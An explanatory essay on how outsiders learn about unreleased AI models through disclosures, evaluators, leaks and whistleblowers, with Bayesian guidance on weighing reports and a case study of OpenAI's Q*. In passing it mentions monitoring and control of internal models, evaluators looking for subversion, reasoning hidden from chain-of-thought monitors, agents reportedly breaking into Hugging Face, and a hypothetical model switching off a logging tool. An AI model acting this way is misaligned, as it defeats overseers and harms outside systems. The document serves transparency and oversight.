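# Leaks, departing staff and whistleblowers as sources on unreleased AI models

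## What outsiders can know about an AI model before release

An unreleased AI model exists inside a company but is not available to the public. The large American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all have such models, and their staff may work with one for months before any customer does. Outsiders learn about the model during that time in two ways. Companies publish documents, file reports with governments and give a few outside testers access. Current and former employees also talk to reporters and officials or write publicly.

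Outsiders have often learned about unreleased models sooner from informal sources than from official ones. In November 2023 the press described an OpenAI project called Q* that the company had not announced. By autumn 2026 people were disputing the design of a far stronger OpenAI model, Astra, and who had told outsiders about it. How much such reports add depends on what companies disclose officially and how late.

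### From training to release

Developers make a large language model in two broad phases. In pre-training, a program processes an enormous body of text and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the text well. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, today largely through reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Engineers save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints, and each one is a working model that someone can load and try.

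Internal testing starts on those checkpoints. Staff measure what the model can do, try to provoke harmful behaviour, and build filters and monitors for it. Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model for its own work, such as writing code, running experiments or producing training data for the next model. It can happen before public release or without one. A model is released when customers can use it, though a chosen group sometimes gets access first.

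AI companies sometimes use a model internally before they finish developing it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that Anthropic's staff widely used a model called Mythos Preview during the later stages of its development, and that OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding system, to debug the training run for Codex releases. An "unreleased model" can therefore be a half-trained checkpoint or a system on which much of the company relies. Readers can learn little from a news story that a lab "has" a model unless they know which of these it is.

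Companies keep strong models internal partly because testing takes time, as does finding the computing capacity to serve millions of users. They may also hold a model back because of its dangers. Anthropic disclosed a large jump in Mythos's cyber capabilities while it was still withholding the model. A company also has a motive to use a model for a while before rivals see it if it believes the productivity gains are large, and Anthropic estimated an average fourfold gain among its own staff from using Mythos Preview. Companies also have reason to keep quiet about a new pre-training run, since competitors would like to know about it well before the product appears.

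People who see only released models can get a wrong idea of how fast the field is moving. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Discussing that estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one step up at Mythos, but that nobody could argue this once the internal models were included.

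### What companies publish and what they file

The most familiar official source is the system card, the document a company publishes with a model to describe its tests, abilities and risks. Because it normally comes out with the model, outsiders learn about the months before release only afterward, though the details can be specific. Anthropic has disclosed that it set aside 24 hours to stress-test Mythos Preview's alignment (whether the model pursues the aims its developers intend) before opening it to wide internal use. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated in the card for a later model, Opus 5.5, that AI was speeding up its research by a factor of at least 1.5. But if a company uses a model internally for work unrelated to a particular release, it need not mention that use in any system card.

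California tried to close some of that gap with SB 53, passed in 2025. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use internally and from a model that gets around human oversight. Every quarter, they must also give the state a confidential summary of their assessments of internal use. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects some employees who report dangers. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies hold most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain the power to check. New York and Illinois have taken up similar frameworks.

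Under SB 53, the public gets a company's framework, which describes procedures, while the facts about a given quarter go to a state office. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies which facts about internal deployment a company must disclose.

Federal testing is even less open. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and the White House finalised a testing framework by the beginning of August. A month later, the administration had not published it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Participation is voluntary, and neither side has to release results or even say that a review took place. The public knows that Astra was reviewed because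 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chose to mention it, calling the process "productive".

### Evaluators inside the companies

External evaluators, outside organisations that a company lets examine its models or records, come closest to seeing what staff see. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. METR reported that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions.

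Outsiders gained deeper access in October, on stricter terms. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It would rather have evaluators examine the material and publish their reasoned conclusions. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that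 is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

Anthropic withheld architecture, a model's internal design, because of a high risk of leaks, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In 2026, some researchers feared that new architectures would let models reason at length without writing the steps down, which would remove the chain of thought that people now read to check on them. An evaluator who isn't allowed to see the design can test how the model behaves, but has a weaker basis for predicting what the next version will hide. A person familiar with the labs' past dealings made a similar point to Reuters about intellectual property in general, saying that what a company guards most closely can be what a risk assessment needs.

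METR's first publications under the deal came out on 5 November. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR could share its top-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure about them. Readers therefore get conclusions from a credible party but have to trust how it weighed the evidence.

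An outside review can correct a company's assessment of its models. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of the document that Anthropic had published in August. METR agreed that the models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders could not have learned this much from the public version, though the review came out almost four months after 15 July.

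On 16 November, OpenAI announced embedded assessments by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that the groups can get model checkpoints, source code, training data and talks with researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs, and that Apollo will see some unreleased models. Apollo said in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its people would spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models subvert their developers' controls. Apollo also has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

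Critics found the terms weak. Mother Jones noted in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and that it selects the staff Apollo may interview. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms it cites come from the announcements themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the deal fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. Time limits outsiders as much as permission does. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July 2026, the three outside investigators had six days on site in total. They had so many records to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI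 agents, whose judgement they rated well below a human researcher's.

### What fuller disclosure would look like

Charnock and colleagues propose what developers should report about internal deployments. They define internal deployment more broadly than usual, to include any model that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", even if customers can use the model too. These tasks are work that shapes the developer's own research, training or infrastructure. They sort the information into four categories and consider what a company might lose by disclosing each.

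| Category | What developers would report | What they might lose |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on tests of AI research skill; the share of internal computing they take up | Hints about strategy and coming training runs, which could also spur rivals |
| Usage | Kinds of task; how long models run without human steering; how much of the change to training code a human expert reviews | Proprietary methods; criticism if oversight is light |
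| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and controls; attempts to fool the monitors; results of misalignment tests | Clues for attackers, or for a misaligned model |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; how staff can raise concerns; how often the rules change | Reputation, if internal processes look weak |

The proposal prioritises four disclosures because they offer the most benefit for the least burden: which worrying behaviours a company monitors and how it plans to respond, how far internal models differ in ability from public ones, what safety measures surround the internal models, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, publishing summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators and trusted evaluators.

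Charnock and colleagues concede that verification is the weak point, since a developer could understate a risk that no outsider can check. They reply that companies have little incentive to mislead, because each report leaves a written record that others can hold against them later. That argument holds only if evidence later emerges that contradicts the record. The evidence might come from an evaluator or a public accident, but often it would have to come from an insider.

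### Leaks, departure statements and whistleblowing

A leak is confidential information passed to a journalist or other outsider without the company's open authorisation. A planted leak looks the same from outside, but the company's leaders have approved what the anonymous source discloses. On 1 September 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it stronger but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting "confused", and the company opened an investigation into the leak.

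A departure statement is an essay, post, interview or testimony by someone who has left a lab and speaks under their own name. Jacob Coxon made one when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He reported his colleagues' beliefs and described no particular model. Whistleblowing is when an insider reports wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside the company who can act on it.

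Trade secret law, confidentiality agreements and the risk of losing equity discourage insiders from disclosing what they know. A trade secret is information, such as a model's design, that is commercially valuable because rivals don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The owner can sue people who disclose it without permission. Confidentiality agreements bar employees from sharing what they learn at work, and normally still apply after they leave. Vested equity is the stake in the company that an employee has already earned by staying for a set time, and it can be worth more than years of salary. OpenAI's exit papers once put departing employees' vested equity at risk unless they promised not to criticize the company.

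Suppose an engineer, Ines, works at Tarn, an invented company. On 3 March she finds that an unreleased model switched off a logging tool during an overnight job. Her colleagues already use the model to write training code, and Tarn plans to release it in September.

If Ines leaks to a reporter, a story appears on 12 March, and subscribers, Tarn's rivals and Tarn's security team all read it. The reporter has not seen the logs and writes that the model "escaped its monitors", which overstates what happened. If Tarn's executives had planted a story instead, perhaps before a funding round, it might have described a model so capable that it works through the night unsupervised, and left out the logging tool.

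If an employee resigns from an AI company and publishes an essay about her concerns, many people may hear of it, and they will know who is speaking. But they won't learn much about the model, because her confidentiality agreement still binds her. She might write that she has watched internal systems slip out of human oversight, without giving a date, naming a model or including a log.

If she blows the whistle, she sends the logs to Tarn's safety committee on 4 March and, when nothing happens, to a state regulator in April. A handful of people then have the fullest and most accurate account that anyone outside her team will get. The public hears nothing unless the regulator acts, which could take a year. In September Tarn publishes its system card, with one sentence about a logging fault that its engineers have since fixed.

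## How much a report from inside should change a reader's mind

Ines's reporter could fit at least five claims into one story about Tarn: the model exists, it can work all night unsupervised, a new training method explains how, Tarn's leaders consider it a breakthrough, and an executive resigned over it. Ines read the logs, so she knows about the first two, but she may only have heard the rest from colleagues. The first reports about OpenAI's Q* similarly mixed claims, linking a research project to the firing of the company's chief executive. Readers who ask whether such a story "is true" have to accept or reject all its claims together.

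| Kind of claim | In the Tarn story | Who could know | What could settle it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Tarn has an unreleased model | Hundreds of staff, some suppliers | Release, or a company document |
| Capability | It works through the night unsupervised | People who use or test it | Test results in a system card |
| Design | A new training method makes this possible | A research team | A technical paper, if Tarn ever publishes one |
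| Importance | It is a breakthrough | Nobody for certain; leaders have opinions | Often nothing, since experts may still disagree after release |
| Consequence | An executive resigned over it | The executive and a few directors | Testimony or court records |

### Reports, repetitions and denials

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The numbers in the example below are illustrative, not measurements of AI reporting.

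Suppose a reader gives a claim about a model's capability a 10% chance of being true before she sees any report. A report would appear 40% of the time if the claim were true and 5% of the time if it were false. Out of 1,000 such claims, 100 are true and produce 40 reports, and the other 900 are false and produce 45. Since 40 of the 85 reports are true, seeing one should raise her belief to 47%.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false, here 40 divided by 5, or 8. How sure the report leaves her also depends on how likely she thought the claim was beforehand. If she already gave the model's existence a 90% chance, the report raises that to about 99%. If she gave a rumoured design a 1% chance, the same ratio raises that to only about 7%. So after reading an article that makes both claims, she can be nearly sure of the first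 and still doubt the second, even if she trusts the source equally on both.

A second report should raise her belief much further if it is independent, meaning that the first report did not make it any more likely, whether the claim is true or false. An independent second report would appear in 16 of the 40 true cases and about 2 of the 45 false ones, so her belief should rise to 88%. If the second reporter spoke to the same person as the first, or merely rewrote the first story, her belief should stay at 47%. Often she can't tell whether the second report is independent. If she thinks it is equally likely to be independent or a repeat, and that a repeat was bound to appear, her belief should rise to about 54%.

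People often fail to discount overlapping reports. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) describes experiments in which many participants counted overlapping information twice, so their beliefs swung too far. The paper gives the news media as a prime example of a source of overlapping signals. Boston College describes a study, led by Susan Shu, of more than 300 merger rumours that surfaced on Twitter between 2009 and 2014. Heavily tweeted rumours were no more likely to come true.

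A company's denial is also evidence, but it is weaker than it sounds if the company would deny some true claims too. If 40 of 85 claims are true, and the company denies 60% of true claims and 90% of false ones, it will deny 24 true claims and about 40 false ones. A denial should then lower a reader's belief in a claim from 47% to 37%. The reader also needs to check which claim the company denied. When OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting on Astra "confused", he might have meant the design, the loss of visible reasoning, or only the way the article connected them.

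A company's silence is harder to interpret. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* explains why people take a failure to deny something as a kind of admission. A source often wants its audience to believe something but also has to be accurate, so if it stays quiet, it probably doesn't believe what it would like to say. That inference works for a company that usually denies false stories. If a company refuses to comment on any unreleased model, its refusal is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the refusal is not evidence either way.

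### Evidence from merger rumours

Takeover rumours in the press are easier to check than leaks about AI, because a bid either follows or doesn't. Ahern and Sosyura (2015), in *Rumor Has It*, searched a large news archive for such rumours from 2000 to 2011 and traced each back to the article that first reported it. They found 501 rumours about 354 companies, in 2,142 articles, and compared them with a database of merger bids. They counted a rumour as accurate if someone publicly bid for the company within a year, whether or not the deal went through.

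A third of the rumours passed that test, but only 15.8% came true within a month. The first article named the right bidder in 15% of cases, partly because many articles named none. 8.4% of the rumours both named the right bidder and came true within a month.

The 33%, like the 47% in the example, is the chance that a claim is true once a newspaper has printed it. It is not a likelihood ratio, and calculating one would require knowing how many rumours, true and false, reporters heard but did not print. The figure also counts real talks that collapsed in private as false rumours, so it probably understates how often reporters described something real. This matters for AI because companies abandon projects there too. Ahern and Sosyura checked whether collapsed talks could explain their main results by looking at public bids that the bidder later withdrew, and found that withdrawals were no more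 common for famous companies.

The odds that a merger rumour came true were 1.65 times as high for a company outside the lists of the world's most valuable brands as for one on them. Yet about 16% of the rumours concerned companies with such a brand, compared with 0.5% of actual mergers. The authors conclude that newspapers may accept weaker stories when the subject attracts readers. If the same is true of reporting on AI, it is a reason to be more sceptical of rumours about OpenAI, which is highly newsworthy.

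The wording of the article helped to separate good rumours from bad ones. The odds of a bid fell by more than half for each extra percentage point of hedging words such as "maybe", "appears" and "conceivable" in the text, although these made up only 0.75% of the average article. The odds were roughly twice as high when the article mentioned a price, and nearly four times as high when it reported that the companies were already in talks as when it only speculated. The comparable details in AI reporting would be a test score, a date or a project's internal name, though a source who wants to mislead can invent those too.

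The target company declined to comment on 46% of the rumours and denied only about 4%. For another 38%, the reporter did not mention having asked. Rumours that the target confirmed were much more likely to be accurate than those it declined to comment on. Denied rumours came true less often, but there were only about 19 of them, too few to rule out chance.

Anonymity did not predict accuracy, but 92% of the rumours came from anonymous sources, so there were few named ones to compare them with. Older reporters, those with a journalism degree and those who specialised in the target's industry were more accurate, while a newspaper's age and circulation made no difference. Bids followed 62.5% of the 24 first reports by Dennis Berman of The Wall Street Journal, compared with 37.6% for the average journalist. For a reader of AI news, this suggests that a reporter's past record is a better guide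 to accuracy than the newspaper that published the story.

Investors had money at stake, but they could only partly tell accurate rumours from inaccurate ones. Share prices rose 6.9% on the day of an accurate rumour and 3.0% on the day of an inaccurate one. Investors overreacted on average, and prices fell by about 1.4% over the next ten days. They also responded more strongly to anonymous sources than to named ones, although anonymous sources were no more accurate. Rumours that several outlets carried on the first day were more likely to come true, in contrast to Shu's result for tweets. Both findings can be right if rival reporters had their own sources, which people passing on a link do not.

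### What silence is worth

If hundreds of people would know about a remarkable development and none of them has talked, a reader should begin to doubt it. The doubt should grow with the number of people who would know and with how likely each one is to leak. If *N* people know and each leaks with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.5% chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is 63% if 200 people know and about 10% if 20 do. Now suppose a reader gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, and assume for simplicity that nobody leaks false claims. If no leak appears, the reader should lower that estimate to about 4% if 200 people would know were the claim true, but only to 9% if 20 would.

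Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a model of this type to estimate how long alleged conspiracies could have stayed secret. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* gives a later version, in which each insider has a small, constant chance of exposing the secret in each unit of time, so time matters as much as the number of insiders. If the 0.5% in the example is a monthly figure, 20 people produce a leak within six months about 45% of the time. The number of insiders can also change, for instance when an AI model passes from a research team to the whole staff. Grimes published equations that allow for this in a correction weeks after the original paper.

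A model like this probably makes silence look more informative than it is, for two reasons. First, Grimes estimated his leak rates from scandals that had come to light. Secrets that held could not enter his sample, so the true rates are probably lower. Second, the model treats each person's chance of leaking as independent, but colleagues share a culture, hear the same warnings from the security team, and own shares in the same company. If a company is equally likely to be loose, with each of 200 people having a 1% chance of leaking, or tight, with nobody leaking, the average chance per person is still 0.5%. But the chance of at least one leak drops from 63% to 43%, so silence is weaker evidence. One leak can also encourage others, or deter them if the first leaker is punished.

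Companies can also limit who knows about their work. A large training run is hard to hide because it takes engineers, electricity and chips, and hundreds of people may know about it. A new idea about a model's architecture can stay within a small team, and Anthropic keeps such details even from METR's evaluators. A lack of reports is therefore some evidence against a huge new model, but very little evidence against a new architecture.

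Silence from insiders raises the probability of a claim only if they would be quieter when the claim is true than when it is false, as might be the case when a team that used to talk freely about its work suddenly stops. Otherwise, silence lowers the probability or leaves it unchanged, so it isn't evidence that the company is hiding something. Restricting access to a project also affects the leaks that do get out. When only 20 people know a project well, a reporter is more likely to hear about it from other employees, who know it from meetings and gossip.

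### Who leaks, and why

In the first example, 5% of false claims still produce a report, and that rate depends on people's motives. The best-studied leakers work for governments. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013), a study of leaks about American national security, repeats the political scientist Stephen Hess's list of motives. Officials leak to feel important, to win a reporter's goodwill, to help or hurt a policy, to settle a grudge, to test the public's reaction, or to expose an abuse. Hess thought the first, vanity, was the most common.

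People who share information about unreleased AI models may have motives that distort what they say. A researcher who is alarmed about a model may describe its worst behaviour and leave out that it happened once in a thousand runs. A team competing for computing power may want its own project to sound crucial, and a rival company gains if a competitor looks reckless. People with shares gain if outsiders think the next model is extraordinary, particularly before a funding round. Reporters are not neutral either, because exclusives help their careers. Suppose insiders report 40% of true claims, and motives like these raise the rate for false claims from 5% to 20%. The likelihood ratio would then fall from 8 to 2, and a report would raise a reader's belief in a claim from 10% to only 18%. Motives also affect which true facts people leak, so a reader could see ten accurate leaks about a model's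 successes and none about its failures.

Leaders leak too. In a survey from the mid-1980s, 42% of current and former senior American officials said they had at least once felt it appropriate to leak to the press, and the researchers thought the real share was higher. Pozen argues that governments tolerate leaks because they want to keep planting information themselves. A planted story lets the White House try out a policy or explain a secret programme without answering for it formally. That works only while readers can't tell which anonymous stories the White House approved, and unauthorised leaks make it harder to tell. Pozen argues that if prosecutors brought a dozen cases a year, readers would assume that most of the remaining anonymous stories were planted. He points out that a handful of prosecutions under President Obama was enough to make critics suspicious of anonymous briefings by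 Obama's officials.

Many leaks fall between authorized and unauthorized disclosure, and Pozen calls them "pleaks". For example, a senior official may have permission to talk to a reporter about a subject, though nobody has approved what she says. In a company, the source might be an executive whose colleagues know she talks to journalists and don't stop her.

Sagar (2013), a politics scholar then at Princeton, disputed Pozen's explanation, arguing that leaks persist because legal and technological limits, and public opinion, keep the government from stopping them. If Pozen is right, an unpunished leak may well have suited the leaders, but if Sagar is right, they may have failed to find the leaker or been unable to act. A company faces fewer of Sagar's obstacles, because it can search its own systems and dismiss people without a trial, so leaving a leak unpunished is a better sign of approval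 there than in government. Even so, a company may leave a known leaker alone for fear that a dismissal would confirm the story.

A leak planted by executives may be true, since they know more about a project than most staff do and a false boast can embarrass them when the model comes out. But they would welcome a flattering story whether or not the model deserved it, so the story's appearance is weak evidence of how important the model is.

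### When a cost makes a source more credible

One way to judge a source's motives is to look at what they were willing to lose by speaking. A costly signal is a sacrifice that an insincere person would be unlikely to make. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, was prepared to lose his equity rather than promise not to criticise the company. Someone who only wanted attention could have got it while risking less money. The signal is stronger when an insincere person would be much less willing than a sincere one to make the same sacrifice, so giving up the same sum is weaker evidence if the source is already rich or expects a better offer from a rival.

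An insider's sacrifice can show that she believes what she says, but she may still be wrong. Suppose the sacrifice removes all doubt about her sincerity, and that someone in her position would come to believe a claim 80% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then about 2.7, which would raise a 10% probability to only 23%. If she says that a model exists, she has probably used it and would almost never believe in one that didn't exist, so her sincerity is nearly enough to establish the claim. If she predicts what the model will do to the world in five years, sincere and well-informed colleagues may disagree with her, and her sacrifice doesn't show which of them is right.

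Anonymous sources may face serious consequences too, but readers can't see them. Pozen notes that most career officials have little to gain from leaking and much to lose, while senior officials risk less and benefit more from knowing reporters. A junior engineer who leaks is therefore often taking a bigger risk than a vice-president who does, yet reporters may describe either as "a person familiar with the matter". The reporter knows which it was, and a careful one can tell readers something about the source's position and interests without naming them. That detail is often more useful than another anonymous source.

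## The 2023 reports about OpenAI's Q* project

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, and by the following Tuesday night Altman was reinstated. The directors had said almost nothing else about why they dismissed him, so reporters were looking hard for a reason. On Wednesday, two news organisations reported that OpenAI had made a research breakthrough, and one of them connected it to the firing.

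### What the reporters published that week

In Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), two unnamed sources said that several staff researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. The reporters had not seen the letter, and its supposed writers did not reply. The sources did not say what danger the letter described.

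Only one of the two people who told Reuters about the letter described a project called Q*, pronounced "Q-star". This person said the new model could solve certain mathematical problems when given vast computing resources. It worked only at the level of grade-school pupils, but that made researchers very optimistic about its future. The same person said some at OpenAI thought Q* might be a breakthrough towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as autonomous systems that surpass humans at most economically valuable work. Reuters could not verify what the model could do.

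The Information published an article that evening, which its reporter Stephanie Palazzolo later described there as "a tad more circumspect" than the Reuters story. The Information's article covered the research and some employees' worries over safeguards, but did not mention a letter. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* covered both accounts. Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor had reportedly built Q* on earlier work by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a member of its board, and a demonstration had been circulating within the company for weeks.

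Within hours, a person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the firing (*A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI*, 2023).

Reuters softened its story. According to the first version, which The Verge quoted, chief technology officer Mira Murati told staff that a letter about Q* "precipitated the board's actions". In an early revision by Anna Tong, Jeffrey Dastin and Krystal Hu (2023), Murati only mentioned the project and said that someone had sent the board a letter. In the fuller text two days later, one of the sources said that OpenAI had "acknowledged" both the project and the letter in an internal message. Both revisions described the letter as one factor in a longer list of grievances. OpenAI's spokesperson said that Murati had told employees what the media reports were about without commenting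 on their accuracy.

Murati's message could fit both descriptions. If she wrote that reporters were about to publish a story about a project called Q* and a letter to the board, a worried employee might read that as confirmation. The Verge wrote that the spokesperson had "refuted" the Reuters account, but the spokesperson disputed only what Murati had meant and did not deny that the letter existed.

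Other outlets then dropped these qualifications when they retold the story. Fortune (2023) stated as fact that OpenAI had acknowledged Q* in an internal email, though Reuters had this from one anonymous person. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, wrote that the letter "was sent by the board", when it was sent to the board. A reader who saw several such articles was still relying on the same two people.

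### Whether Q* existed and what it could do

Altman came close to confirming the project a week later. BGR's *Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q\* AI Breakthrough?* reported his reply when The Verge asked him about Q*: "No particular comment on that unfortunate leak." Calling the leak unfortunate implies that it contained something real, and he could have called the story false. Two people familiar with the project also confirmed to The Atlantic that OpenAI was working on the algorithm and had applied it to mathematical problems. In March 2024 Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that OpenAI was not ready to talk about Q*. Together, these statements leave almost no doubt that the project existed.

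The mathematical claim is harder to assess, because the reported result seemed unremarkable. OpenAI had announced in March 2023 that GPT-4, its best public model, answered 92% of the questions correctly on a standard set of grade-school word problems. Matching that score would not obviously explain the researchers' excitement. The Information reported that the model solved problems it had not seen before, which helps a little to explain it, since a model can also get answers right by reproducing solutions from its training data. The researchers may have been impressed by how the model improved, or by how small it was. Reuters' source did not give a test, a score or a comparison, and readers needed at least one of them to judge the claim.

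Some outsiders dismissed the reports for a bad reason. Someone had posted a screenshot of an answer from Microsoft's Bing, which ran on OpenAI's technology, stating that Australia does not exist. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of language models, replied sarcastically that he was glad OpenAI had made its breakthrough. But Bing was a released product, so its mistakes came from technology OpenAI had shipped months earlier and were poor evidence about a new method inside the company.

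Staff could have considered Q* a possible breakthrough even if it wasn't one. Reuters and The Information each had a source who said that some staff saw it that way. The Atlantic's two sources doubted that the work was impressive enough to provoke some colleagues' fears. These accounts are consistent if OpenAI's staff disagreed about Q*, as people usually do about early research.

### The letter and the firing

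The claim about the letter held up less well. AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) reports that, a week after the Reuters story, two people familiar with the board's thinking told the news site The Messenger that the directors had received no letter and that it was unclear whether anyone had written one. Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI 'Breakthrough'* had pointed out that The Verge's denial rested on one source, against Reuters' two. The Messenger's sources raised the number denying that the board received a letter to three, although one of them may also have been The Verge's source.

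The sources' positions matter more here than their number. People close to the directors would know whether a letter had arrived. Researchers would know whether colleagues had written one, but might assume that it had been delivered. Both groups could therefore have been honest if someone drafted a letter and never sent it. The board's side did have a motive to deny the story, since ignoring the warning or keeping it from the public would look bad. Nobody has since produced a copy or come forward as an author.

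There is much more evidence about why the board fired Altman. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for the last two days of the crisis, said at the time that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to fire him, wrote when she resigned that they had not been trying to slow down the company's work. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI did not publish the full report.

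Toner gave a longer account two months later, which Hetzner (2024) covered in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She complained about Altman's dealings with the board, which had learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a 2025 summary of an inside account of the crisis, adds that directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. It also describes Murati, Toner and Sutskever documenting his conduct before the vote.

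Some of these people later testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026. Toner said a starting point was Sutskever coming to her with his concerns, but there was "no one single cause", according to Click2Houston (2026). In a video deposition, another former director, Tasha McCauley, described "buckets of concerns": Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies, and complaints from senior leaders. The Mendocino Voice's (2026) fairly detailed report of her evidence does not mention Q* or a letter from researchers. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* summarised the former directors' grounds as honesty, candour and resistance to board oversight.

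Musk's lawyers had a reason to raise Q* if the evidence supported the 2023 story. His first complaint against OpenAI, in February 2024, alleged that Q* had a strong claim to be AGI. If a director had testified that a frightening discovery led to the firing, it would have greatly helped his case. The directors risked a perjury charge if they lied, although they also had reputations to defend.

Sutskever's testimony makes a sudden scientific scare seem even less likely as the cause of Altman's removal. Mint's *Ilya Sutskever makes bombshell revelation on OpenAI-Anthropic merger* reported that he had spent nearly a year collecting evidence of what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying". In an October 2025 deposition, he said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and was waiting for a board on which most directors were not obviously friendly to Altman. If that is right,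 his effort began well before the Q* demonstration circulated within the company.

Sutskever also revealed that he had written a document that could explain the rumour. At the independent directors' request, he had sent them a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, using a disappearing email because he feared a leak. Part of it described Altman telling him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. An employee who heard that Sutskever had written to the board, and who knew that colleagues were nervous about his research, could easily have combined the two into a letter about Q*. This is conjecture, and it does not explain why Reuters' sources spoke of several researchers, but it shows how two people could sincerely describe a letter that nobody had sent.

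Safety did play some part in the dispute. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board (Dupré 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Musk's lawyers made a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had announced before the firing. Reuters' sources had listed concerns about commercialising advances too early, so they were partly right about the directors' worries. However, Sutskever had included the GPT-4 Turbo episode in his memo on Murati's word and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He said in his deposition that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

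### From Q* to Strawberry and o1

In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had a reasoning project code-named Strawberry, formerly called Q*. This time the reporters had seen an internal document, which described plans for models that would navigate the internet on their own to do what the company called "deep research". Two people said that earlier that year they had watched what OpenAI staff told them were demonstrations of Q*, in which the system answered hard science and mathematics questions. When asked about the project, OpenAI's spokesperson spoke generally about reasoning research and did not mention Strawberry.

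One source compared Strawberry to the Self-Taught Reasoner, a 2022 Stanford method in which a language model writes out its reasoning for many problems with known answers. The model is then trained on the attempts that reached the right answer, and the process repeats. The comparison fits a November 2023 report in The Information, whose source said that Sutskever's breakthrough involved training on computer-generated data instead of text from the internet.

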